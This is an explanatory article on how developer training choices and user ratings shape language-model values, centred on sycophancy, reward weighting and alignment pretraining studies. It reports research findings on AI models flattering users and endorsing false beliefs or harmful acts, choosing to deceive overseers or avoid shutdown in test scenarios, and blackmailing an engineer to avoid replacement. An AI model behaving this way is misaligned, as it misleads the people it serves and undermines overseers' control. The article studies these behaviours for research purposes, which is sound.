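# When developer curation and public selection pull a model's values in opposite directions

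## How developers and users each select what a model becomes

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Widely used assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. People who use an assistant for long enough notice that it has a character, meaning values, manner and dispositions that stay much the same across conversations. Character varies between assistants, so one may be blunt and another effusive.

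A model's character emerges from selection by its developer and its users, rather than from programmers writing it line by line. The developer, the company that builds the model, chooses the training text, decides how the model should behave and rewards the answers it approves of. These choices make up developer curation. Users rate answers, return to some models and abandon others, and pass on outputs they like. Public selection is the combined effect of these actions on which outputs and models survive. Much of the time developers and users want the same thing, such as code that runs, but their choices can also pull a model's values in opposite directions.

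### From raw text to assistant

Training begins with pre-training, in which the developer collects an enormous amount of text and adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) until the model predicts that text well. The result is a base model, which can continue a recipe, a legal brief or a forum argument but has no consistent way of answering questions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by humans or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and the training system scores them and updates the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

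Such a score is a reward signal, and OpenAI combines several. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written rules, and whether users like it. The choice of signals and their weights shapes the model's final behaviour. OpenAI says each signal "has its quirks", which is one reason it keeps experimenting with new ones.

Companies seldom publish the weights they give to different training signals, but *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a set from Meta. The researchers trained three versions of a Llama model, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. A third signal, which predicted whether a user would react to an answer with a heart emoji, had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The rest of the training was identical, so the weight Meta's engineers chose for the third signal determined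 how much users influenced the model.

People cannot score every answer by hand during training, so developers train a preference model to do it. Human judges compare pairs of answers, the preference model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward signal. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, notes that this kind of human feedback is still central to post-training and that most of the comparisons record short-term preferences. A judge who has just read two answers cannot know which would have served the asker better a month later.

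Developers also write behaviour specifications, which state how their models should behave. The two best-known examples work rather differently. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's specification as a document mainly for human readers, which staff use to train and evaluate models. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's counterpart, Askell and Carlsmith address the model itself and explain at length the reasons behind each value. Claude then uses the text to produce training material for later versions. According to Anthropic, this material includes conversations where the constitution might be relevant, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses. Those rankings can replace the human comparisons used elsewhere, so the specification can shape the model without relying on users' preferences.

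A specification records what a developer intends, and a model's behaviour can fall short of it. OpenAI aims to write its specification zero to three months ahead of what its models do. It says the gap also arises because training sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, no training covers every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models adhere to such specifications, also reports significant gaps. OpenAI now tracks the gap in its own models with the test suite that Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*.

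### Five routes from users to the model

Users' choices influence this process at several points. These differ in whether the developer can reject the signal and in how long the effect lasts.

| Route | Can the developer refuse the signal? | Does the effect outlast the conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and side-by-side choices | Yes, by leaving them out of training | Yes, once training uses them |
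| A/B tests and return rates | Yes, by releasing the less popular version | Yes, through the choice of version to release |
| Switching between products | No | Yes, through revenue and the mix of remaining users |
| Steering within a conversation | In part: fixed rules should hold, defaults give way | Usually not, unless memory or training data preserves it |
| Shared outputs in later training data | In part: filters miss some | Yes, in later models |

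Users influence a model most directly through ratings. They click thumbs up or thumbs down, or pick the better of two answers, and the developer turns the clicks into a reward signal. At Meta, Han and colleagues used a million examples from the company's chatbot to train a predictor of when users would react with a heart. Compared with a version of the model trained without this signal, the version that gave it a weight of 0.1 drew 9.7% more hearts from real users, and the version that gave it a weight of 0.3 drew 28% more. Developers can also use ratings to choose among finished models. Across ten earlier versions, none optimised for hearts, the predictor's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts each version later received. The Meta team proposes using the score, together with other checks, to decide which models to release.

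An A/B test gives different users different versions of a product and compares how they respond. OpenAI runs small ones before it releases an update, and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Return rates are another signal of what users prefer. Han and colleagues counted users as retained if they were still active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of first-day answers that earned a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. This correlation does not establish that pleasing answers bring people back, but it gives a company that wants to retain users a reason to care about hearts. A developer can still overrule a test result, and OpenAI has publicly committed to optimising responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit them.

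When users leave, the developer can decline to change its model, but it still loses those customers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies on similar pressure among businesses that build applications on OpenAI's models. It gives them broad latitude, on the expectation that those with overly restrictive rules "will be less competitive in an open market". The same reasoning applies to the companies that make the models. Askell and Carlsmith concede that Anthropic has a commercial incentive that might affect which traits it brings out in Claude. Switching also changes who rates each model. Different models attract different groups of people, as Sharma and colleagues note, so a model's next batch of ratings comes disproportionately from people who liked it enough to stay.

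Steering works within a single conversation. A user can shift the model's persona, the character it is playing at that moment, by asking for a different tone, setting up a role-play or repeatedly pressing a point. Developers try to limit this shift in advance. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest, and no user can override them. They mostly prohibit conduct that could contribute to catastrophe or direct physical harm. Guidelines rank lowest, and context alone can override them. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. Defaults on truthfulness and objectivity rank between the two. A user can override them only with an explicit instruction, because OpenAI does not want them to "quietly drift based on vibes". Askell and Carlsmith make a similar distinction for Claude, which may adapt its tone to the setting but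 should keep the same values.

A model's weights do not change during a conversation, so each new conversation normally starts afresh. Memory features are a partial exception because they carry information about a user from one conversation to the next. OpenAI has seen memory make flattery worse in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect.

Users influence models most slowly through what they post online. People share transcripts, screenshots and commentary about what a model did, and some of this text ends up in the data developers use to pre-train the next generation of models. Researchers at Anthropic accounted for this in experiments based on a test scenario that the company had described in a blog post. They used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 because both had finished pre-training before the post appeared, so neither model could know the scenario. Their precaution shows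 that online text can reach later models, but not how much of it does or how strongly it affects them. Developers can filter out such text only to the extent that they can recognise it. Theorists have modelled the resulting loop, in which two curators with different tastes choose the data for each successive model.

### When two selectors conflict

Two selectors conflict when they rank the same answers differently, regardless of how strong their preferences are. If a developer mildly prefers one answer and users strongly prefer it, the two do not conflict, because both rank it first.

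Suppose someone pastes in a cover letter and asks whether it is ready to send. A candid answer points out that the letter never mentions the job on offer and mostly repeats the CV, and suggests two changes. A flattering answer calls the letter excellent and wishes the applicant luck. OpenAI wants its models to give critical feedback when appropriate, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the instruction "don't be sycophantic" from OpenAI's specification. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. Askell and Carlsmith rule out even the white lie of claiming to love an unwelcome gift, and want Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. If most users rate the flattering answer higher, developers and users are selecting for opposite responses to this request.

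Which answer training then favours depends on the weights. Write *D* for the developer's score of an answer and *U* for the users' score, and let the total reward be *a* × *D* + *b* × *U*. The flattering answer wins when

*b* × [*U*(flattering) − *U*(candid)] > *a* × [*D*(candid) − *D*(flattering)].

In an invented example, the developer scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while users score them 0.4 and 0.8. If the developer's scores have weight *a* = 0.7 and the users' have weight *b* = 0.3, the candid answer wins by 0.68 to 0.66. If the weights change to *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.68 to 0.64, even though neither party has changed its scores. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse what the model learns to do, and OpenAI suspects that something similar happened with the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

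In practice, the signals agree on some requests and conflict on others. Han and colleagues found that hearts generally rose with helpfulness but conflicted with safety. One cause was that users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a correct one, so the heart predictor sometimes gave lower scores to refusals that the safety signal was meant to protect. The version with the heaviest weight on hearts also lost 16% on the helpfulness score, compared with 4% for the moderate version. That loss is weaker evidence of conflict, because the Meta team attributes it at least partly to a fixed training budget, where more training on one goal leaves less for another.

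Users' own rankings can shift with time. Sharma and colleagues looked at Claude conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for instance by scripting messages to a partner word for word. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. But where there were signs that a user had acted on such a script, often with regret, approval fell well below average. Users rated whole conversations and never saw what a more careful assistant would have written, so the ratings do not strictly show how they would rank two answers to the same request. They do suggest that a user could rate an answer one way on the spot and another way a week later.

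Each selector is also made up of many people. Dozens of people have written parts of OpenAI's specification, and the company's research, product, safety, legal and communications staff give input on it. Before an update is released, experienced testers talk to the model and judge whether it feels right, while an A/B test measures what a sample of users did. A product team that favours the version with the better usage figures brings the public's choice into the developer's decision. The paid annotators whose comparisons train preference models are another group. The Meta team argues for using hearts because annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of ordinary users.

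Users who give feedback are also an unrepresentative sample. Only about one in a thousand of the Meta chatbot's messages receives a heart, and the hearts cluster in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where people bond with the AI. A satisfied user who wanted help with a spreadsheet probably clicked nothing. Pooling the ratings also hides disagreement among users. If 60 of 100 applicants prefer a flattering verdict on their cover letter and 40 prefer a candid one, a preference model that cannot distinguish the two groups will score flattery higher for all 100.

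## What developers filter and train for, and how well it lasts

Before any user rates a model's answers, its developer has shaped the model in several stages. The developer removes some documents from the pre-training text and adds others. It then fine-tunes the model on a smaller set of chosen examples and rewards answers that fit its behaviour specification. More training usually follows each step and can weaken that step's effect on the model's character.

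### What the specifications ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution (Askell and Carlsmith) both reject flattery. The Model Spec says that the facts in an answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question, and that the model should not change its position merely to agree. The constitution lets Claude choose what to emphasise and frame bad news kindly, as long as it does not mislead.

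Under the constitution's guidance on engagement, Claude may write code for someone who doesn't want to learn programming, because that person would endorse this reliance on reflection. Claude should not foster reliance that goes against the person's interests.

Under both documents, the model should also respect users' choices, which makes the rule against flattery harder to apply. An applicant who wants only encouragement about a cover letter is making a choice about their own affairs, but is also inviting flattery. An explicit request for praise could override the Model Spec's truthfulness defaults, but the constitution's ban on white lies would still apply.

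### Removing documents before pre-training

Filtering works well when the developer wants a model to lack some specific knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology relevant to biological weapons. They used a language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. A text search flagged every pre-training document that contained at least two of the terms, and the team removed all of them, 8.4% of the total. For a final phase of training on higher-quality text, they also tried a less strict filter, which used a small classifier to identify harmless documents among those flagged and keep them, and removed about half as many documents.

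The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). On the harder of two tests of the unwanted biology knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they matched an unfiltered model in general knowledge.

The effect also lasted. To simulate an attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models still resisted the attack after 10,000 training steps, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards added after pre-training. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing biology knowledge. However, filtering did not stop the models from using an answer contained in a passage in the prompt.

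Values are harder to filter out than facts. O'Brien and colleagues cite two other teams that removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from pre-training data. After safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because models learn facts and values differently. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so a model that never reads them cannot reconstruct it. A tendency such as rudeness or compliance requires no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost any text. Flattery looks like such a tendency. If a developer deleted every essay on flattery, the model would still learn it from thank-you letters, product reviews and job references.

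### Letting each model filter the next one's data

If one round of filtering helps, a developer could repeat it. Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposes doing so in a loop:

1. Train a model on the current collection of documents.
2. Have the model score every document against a written constitution that defines harmful content.
3. Remove the documents whose scores reach a set threshold.
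4. Train a new model on what remains, and repeat.

The loop must eventually stop, because it only removes documents and the collection is finite. At that point, the latest model removes nothing more from its training data. This guarantees consistency but not good values, since a badly written constitution would lead to a collection with the same flaws.

Young also calculates how fast harmful text would disappear. If each round removes a fraction *p* of the remaining harmful documents, the fraction left after *n* rounds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.5, three rounds leave 12.5%. The formula depends on each model catching documents that the previous one missed, because a filter that made the same judgements twice would remove nothing the second time. Young acknowledges that returns may diminish, but argues that a second round would still be worthwhile. If the first round catches 80% of harmful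 documents and the second catches half of the rest, 10% remain.

How much useful knowledge a filter removes depends on how many documents are dual-use, meaning both harmful and useful, such as a chemistry text that could help with medicines or weapons. Let *S* be the share of harmful documents removed, *B* the number of dual-use documents, and *U* the number of useful documents. By Young's theorem, the share of useful documents lost is at most *S* × *B*/*U*, but only if the filter spares harmless documents and removes dual-use ones no more often than other harmful ones. Suppose a collection has 1,000 useful documents and 200 harmful ones, with 100 in both groups. If the filter meets those conditions, removing half of the harmful documents removes at most 5% of the useful ones. If the half removed consists of the 100 dual-use documents, the loss is 10%.

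A less drastic variant keeps every document but changes how often it appears in training. The model compares documents in pairs, and those that win more comparisons appear more often in the next round. Dual-use texts can then stay in the collection at a low frequency.

Nobody appears to have tested the full loop, in which each model filters the training data for the next. Young ran no experiments and calls on groups that can afford pre-training to run them. Meta reportedly used Llama 2 to filter data for Llama 3, but that is only one step. The main uncertainty is whether training a model on fewer harmful texts makes it better or worse at recognising them. Each new model may also interpret the fixed constitution differently, so the developer's standards could shift over several rounds without any pressure from users.

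### Adding text about how AI systems behave

Developers can also add documents that show the behaviour they want. Web text contains a great deal about AI, including films about murderous computers and research papers on deceptive models. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model learns from such text how an AI is supposed to behave. They trained four models, again with 6.9 billion weights:

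- one on ordinary web text;
- one on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out;
- one on ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and act badly;
- one on ordinary text plus about 1% of similar documents in which they act well.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios, each with one acceptable action and one harmful but tempting one, such as deceiving its overseers or avoiding shutdown.

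| Pre-training text | Harmful choices, scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering changed behaviour here, so it can affect values, but adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones.

Much of that advantage survived post-training. All four models received the same supervised fine-tuning, then training to prefer the better of two answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose earlier training included good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to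 bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

The advantage largely disappeared in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026. OpenAI took a model the size of its o4-mini and trained copies on 340 million tokens of either good or bad examples from Tice. This step is called mid-training because it falls between pre-training and post-training. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training. On Tice's own scenarios, good examples still led to better choices than bad ones, but by a smaller margin. On most tests in ordinary conversation, the two versions scored about the same, and both matched or beat a model without mid-training. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the average scores of all three did not differ significantly. OpenAI's tentative explanation is that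 good and bad examples both make AI misbehaviour a more prominent topic for the model, which would mean the topic matters more than whether the AI in the examples behaves well.

Anthropic reports more durable gains. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI characters. This training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a fictional test where an AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement. In a separate experiment, the benefits of constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning. However, that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to technical problems. The two companies also used different documents, models and tests, so we cannot tell from this comparison which difference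 mattered.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) varied the later training directly in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that shares out work fairly or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained a model with about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and cost favored the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

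The team repeated the fine-tuning but changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that the clerk chose the cheapest crew over the charter's choice. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. The reverse change had a similar but weaker effect. A model trained on documents about profit-seeking clerks chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, but only 46% of the time when 2% of the examples favoured the charter.

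The 2% of examples could shift the model's motive because they were the only part of the fine-tuning that distinguished the two motives, since the rest fitted either one. But when the researchers included equal numbers of examples for each motive, 10% of the total apiece, the motive from mid-training still weakened. The researchers, not users, supplied the conflicting examples, so the experiment does not measure the effect of real ratings. It does suggest that a small, consistent preference in later data can override a much larger body of earlier text when the rest of the later data is ambiguous.

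In conversation, the model with 2% conflicting examples discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as the one without them. A developer who checked the model's values only by asking about them would have missed the reversal.

Values may last better when training on them starts earlier. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of pre-training documents. In each reflection, an assistant responds to the preceding text in light of a constitution. Some models were trained on these reflections throughout pre-training and others only near the end. In the larger of two experiments, with 3-billion-weight models, early exposure reduced risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas by 19 percentage points more than late exposure. The models exposed early also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among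 their values, while all the others, including one trained on filtered text, ranked learning and creativity highest.

The advantage of starting early was only about 4 points in the smaller experiment, so it may grow with scale. Late exposure worked at least as well as early exposure for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its developer's rules. Tice and colleagues found that examples added in the last 1% of training achieved most of the benefit on their scenarios. A late addition may be enough to change specific responses, while a broader change in priorities takes longer.

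### Fine-tuning on examples of character

Fine-tuning lets a developer describe a character directly. Companies publish few details of how they do this, but Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues released a complete method in *Open Character Training* (2025). They started with about ten first-person statements for each character, such as one about being willing to tease gently. A larger teacher model was given the statements and answered prompts in character. The model in training answered the same prompts without the statements, and the researchers then trained it to favor the teacher's answers over its own.

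Next, the model produced 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself. The team then fine-tuned it on this text to fill in details that the original statements left out.

The researchers created 11 characters in each of three small models. To see what had changed, they told a model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and had another model judge which it had chosen. They used thousands of these choices to rank about 150 traits. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after all three had learned the same loving character. Small differences in wording also mattered. A character devoted to human flourishing was less sycophantic than the loving one, although both sound benign.

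The new characters held up well when prompts told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their true selves. In another test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation, the trained version wrote the second, and a classifier tried to identify the character from that second answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier scored 0.95 out of 1 after the full training and 0.79 when the training left out the self-written material.

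These tests measure how well the characters resist prompts. Maiya and colleagues did not report what happens to the characters after further training, so their results cannot show whether a character would persist through a round of optimisation for user ratings. The same method also produced a sycophantic assistant and a malicious one, so it does not favour good characters.

The content of training examples can matter more than their number. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI declines to act unethically. The scenarios closely resembled the company's tests, yet harmful behaviour on those tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

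Training worked even better with less obvious examples, in which Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma instead of facing one itself. Training on just 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced the rate to about 1%, which had taken roughly 85 million tokens with examples resembling the tests. Most of the benefit came from an editing step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

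The training had also made good behaviour depend partly on the model's name. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The team thinks the model then fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about how AI characters behave.

### Rewarding answers that fit the specification

Reinforcement learning moves a model towards its specification only if the scores reflect that specification. Kutasov and colleagues found a case where they did not when they used the preference model from Claude's own training to select good examples of ethical behaviour. The selected examples worked even worse than the first set of 10,000. The researchers concluded that the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging how an AI should behave when acting on its own. Rewarding high scores from such a preference model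 would reinforce its mistakes.

Better-targeted rewards can have broad effects. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Scores improved on dozens of tests, including in areas the training didn't cover, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

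It is less clear whether such gains survive long training on unrelated goals. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had developed post-training methods to reduce failures such as sycophancy, but it did not test whether the improvements lasted through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. Baines and colleagues found that gains also depend on the type of training. After supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous assignments, documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points in one model. The gain was only 8 points when reinforcement learning on similar assignments replaced the fine-tuning and the model answered without reasoning first.

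Developers can limit such losses by including examples from earlier training in later training. Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material unrelated to values. Every model then did worse on the value tests, although those with early reflections still scored higher than the others. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate of attacks rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. When the researchers mixed in 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training, the rate returned to about 2% and the value scores also recovered.

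## How user ratings reward flattery

User ratings enter in post-training, a late stage when a small, consistent preference can override much of the earlier training. Most of the consistent preferences users show in their ratings help the developer, such as preferring answers that work, but users also tend to like being told they are right.

### Turning approval into a score

Developers have good reasons to train on their users' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) list three in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The ratings are free, whereas annotators have to be paid. Satisfied users use the product more, which benefits the company. Ratings can also teach a model to adapt to each person.

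When a user picks the better of two answers, the developer can train a preference model on the choice. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives every answer a score *r* and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)).

If 60% of people prefer answer A, the gap between the two scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A user who gives a thumbs up or down, however, rates one answer without comparing it to another. Williams and colleagues trained directly on such labels, using a method that makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely.

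Neither kind of rating records why someone preferred an answer, so the score rises whether they chose it because it was correct, because it was clear or because it agreed with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), a team led by Mrinank Sharma analysed human comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. According to the summary of that study in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), judges were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and optimising against preference models sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement.

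### An illustrative calculation

In the earlier cover-letter example, a modest change in weights reversed which answer scored higher. To work out how much such a change affects the model's behaviour, start from a similar total:

*R* = *w*S × *R*spec + *w*U × *R*user, with *w*S + *w*U = 1.

Here *R*spec is the developer's score, for fit with the behaviour specification, and *R*user is the users' score. The numbers below are invented.

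| Answer | *R*spec | *R*user | *R* when *w*U = 0.5 | *R* when *w*U = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Flattering | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The candid answer scores 0.9 − 0.4*w*U in total and the flattering answer scores 0.4 + 0.4*w*U, so the flattering answer scores higher once *w*U exceeds 0.625. The threshold is above 0.5 because the developer favors the candid answer by 0.5, while users favor the flattering one by only 0.3.

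The totals show which answer scores higher, but not how often the trained model will give it, which also depends on how hard training pushes towards high scores. In the standard formulation, training rewards the model for high-scoring answers and penalises it for moving away from its starting behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the known solution, in which training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(β*R*), where β is the optimisation pressure, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

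With β = 50, which is the same as dividing *R* by 0.02, the odds of flattery over candour change by a factor of

exp[(*R*flattering − *R*candid) / 0.02].

When *w*U is 0.5, the difference in reward is −0.10 and the factor is e^−5, or about 1/148. When *w*U is 0.7, the difference is +0.06 and the factor is e^3, or about 20. A model that flattered 20% of the time before training would flatter about 0.2% of the time afterward in the first case and about 83% in the second.

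Weaker pressure makes the change much smaller. If the divisor is 0.2 instead of 0.02, the same model would flatter 13% of the time with the lower weight and 25% with the higher one. Real training methods only approximate the formula, and the right value of β varies between systems, so the example cannot predict how any actual product will respond to a change in weights.

### When optimisation amplifies flattery

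Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied, and prove under what conditions post-training makes it more common. The change in the rate of agreement is proportional to the covariance between agreeing and the weight exp(β*R*) in the starting model's answers, so sycophancy increases if answers that agree receive more of this weight, on average, than answers that correct the user. Under light optimization pressure, it increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrective ones.

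Under heavy pressure, average reward can be misleading because the exponential favours the very highest scores. Suppose every candid answer scores 0.6, while 95% of flattering answers score 0.5 and the other 5%, which are unusually charming, score 0.8. Flattery then has the lower average, at 0.515. With a divisor of 0.1, training cuts the odds of flattery by about 28%. With a divisor of 0.02, the charming answers outweigh all the others, and the odds of flattery rise about 1,100-fold. A developer who tested this reward in a light training run would see flattery decline, but could then see it increase in a longer run.

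The starting model matters too. If it almost never endorses a false belief, training has little to amplify. If a model corrects the user 999 times in 1,000, even the factor of 20 from the earlier example would raise its rate of flattery to only about 2%. This is one way earlier developer curation can limit the effect of later ratings.

The same reasoning applies to best-of-*N* sampling, in which a model writes *N* answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. A larger *N* selects more strongly for whatever is common among top-scoring answers, including flattery.

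Optimisation can also turn a modest majority preference among judges into near-uniform behaviour by the model. If 60% of judges prefer agreement, the Bradley–Terry gap is 0.41, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β. The same 60–40 split therefore gives a factor of 1.5 when β = 1 and about 58 when β = 10.

Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that rewards often favoured agreement with the user, though not on every prompt, and that this bias changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. They trace the bias to the human comparisons used to train the reward, since optimisation can amplify a bias in the reward but cannot create one.

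### What people reward when they ask for advice

A false statement about geography is easy to check, but people also ask models whether they have behaved well. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study published in *Science* in March, call excessive approval of a user's actions or self-image "social sycophancy". They tested 11 models on three sets of prompts:

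- 3,027 requests for personal advice;
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all with a community verdict that they were;
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document.

The main measure was the share of answers that endorsed the user's action, out of all answers that took an explicit position on it.

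The article reports that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but tables in an earlier version, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), show that this figure is a gap in percentage points. On the advice requests, humans endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models 77% to 94%, averaging about 87%. The gap is 48 points, a relative increase of more than 120%. The 49 seems to be the average of this gap and the results for the other two sets, 51 and 47. The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero by construction, and the article gives no human rate for the harmful acts.

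These percentages leave out most of the answers to the advice requests. Between 57% and 86% of each model's answers were neutral or endorsed the action only implicitly, and the researchers excluded them because human annotators could not reliably tell those two categories apart. When they counted explicit endorsements as a share of all answers, nine of the 11 models still exceeded the human rate. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also old by now, as testing ended in August 2025.

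The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that endorsement rates on the Reddit posts ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen, so the highest rates were not inevitable for a chatbot. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* cites another result, in which models validated whichever side's perspective they were given in a moral conflict. A lenient moral outlook could explain some of the Reddit endorsements, but not this result.

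Cheng and colleagues then studied the effect on people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to treat the participant's actions as justified or to treat them as unjustified.

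In the live chats, participants who received flattering replies rated their own behaviour as 25% more right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where participants rated their behaviour as 43% to 62% more right and were 21% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

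Participants also trusted and preferred the flattering model. They rated its answers 9% to 15% higher in quality across the three experiments. In the live chats, they trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. Few seemed to recognise the flattery. In their written reflections, 7% of participants with the flattering model described it as objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% with the critical one.

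The design probably exaggerates the preference for flattery, because the alternative was a chatbot told to regard the participant's conduct as "morally unacceptable", which is much harsher than the tactful candour that developers ask for. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition. Each participant also saw only one version, so nobody chose between the two, and participants reported whether they intended to return, not whether they did. In the live chats, the researchers deliberately selected conflicts in which either side might have a case, so some of the people whom the chatbot supported may have been right.

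A company could still reasonably conclude from such ratings that customers want approval. The Decoder reports that, according to former Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin, one developer deliberately trained its model to flatter users after they reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities. This is only one person's account, but if it is accurate, the developer changed its training goal to match what users liked.

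### What Claude users approve of

The participants in these experiments knew they were in a study. Sharma and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in ordinary use. Claude models classified their 1.5 million conversations, all from one week in December 2025, by three risks, which the team calls forms of "disempowerment potential":

- reality distortion, when the assistant supports a false or unfounded belief;
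- value judgement distortion, when the user hands over a moral judgement, such as whether a partner is a bad person;
- action distortion, when the user hands over a decision or action that depends on their values.

Severe cases were rare. Reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two types also occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, an assistant would produce about 76,000 severe cases of reality distortion daily. Reality distortion happened most often through sycophantic validation and less often through outright fabrication. In some of the worst conversations, Claude told users that ordinary events confirmed a conspiracy against them.

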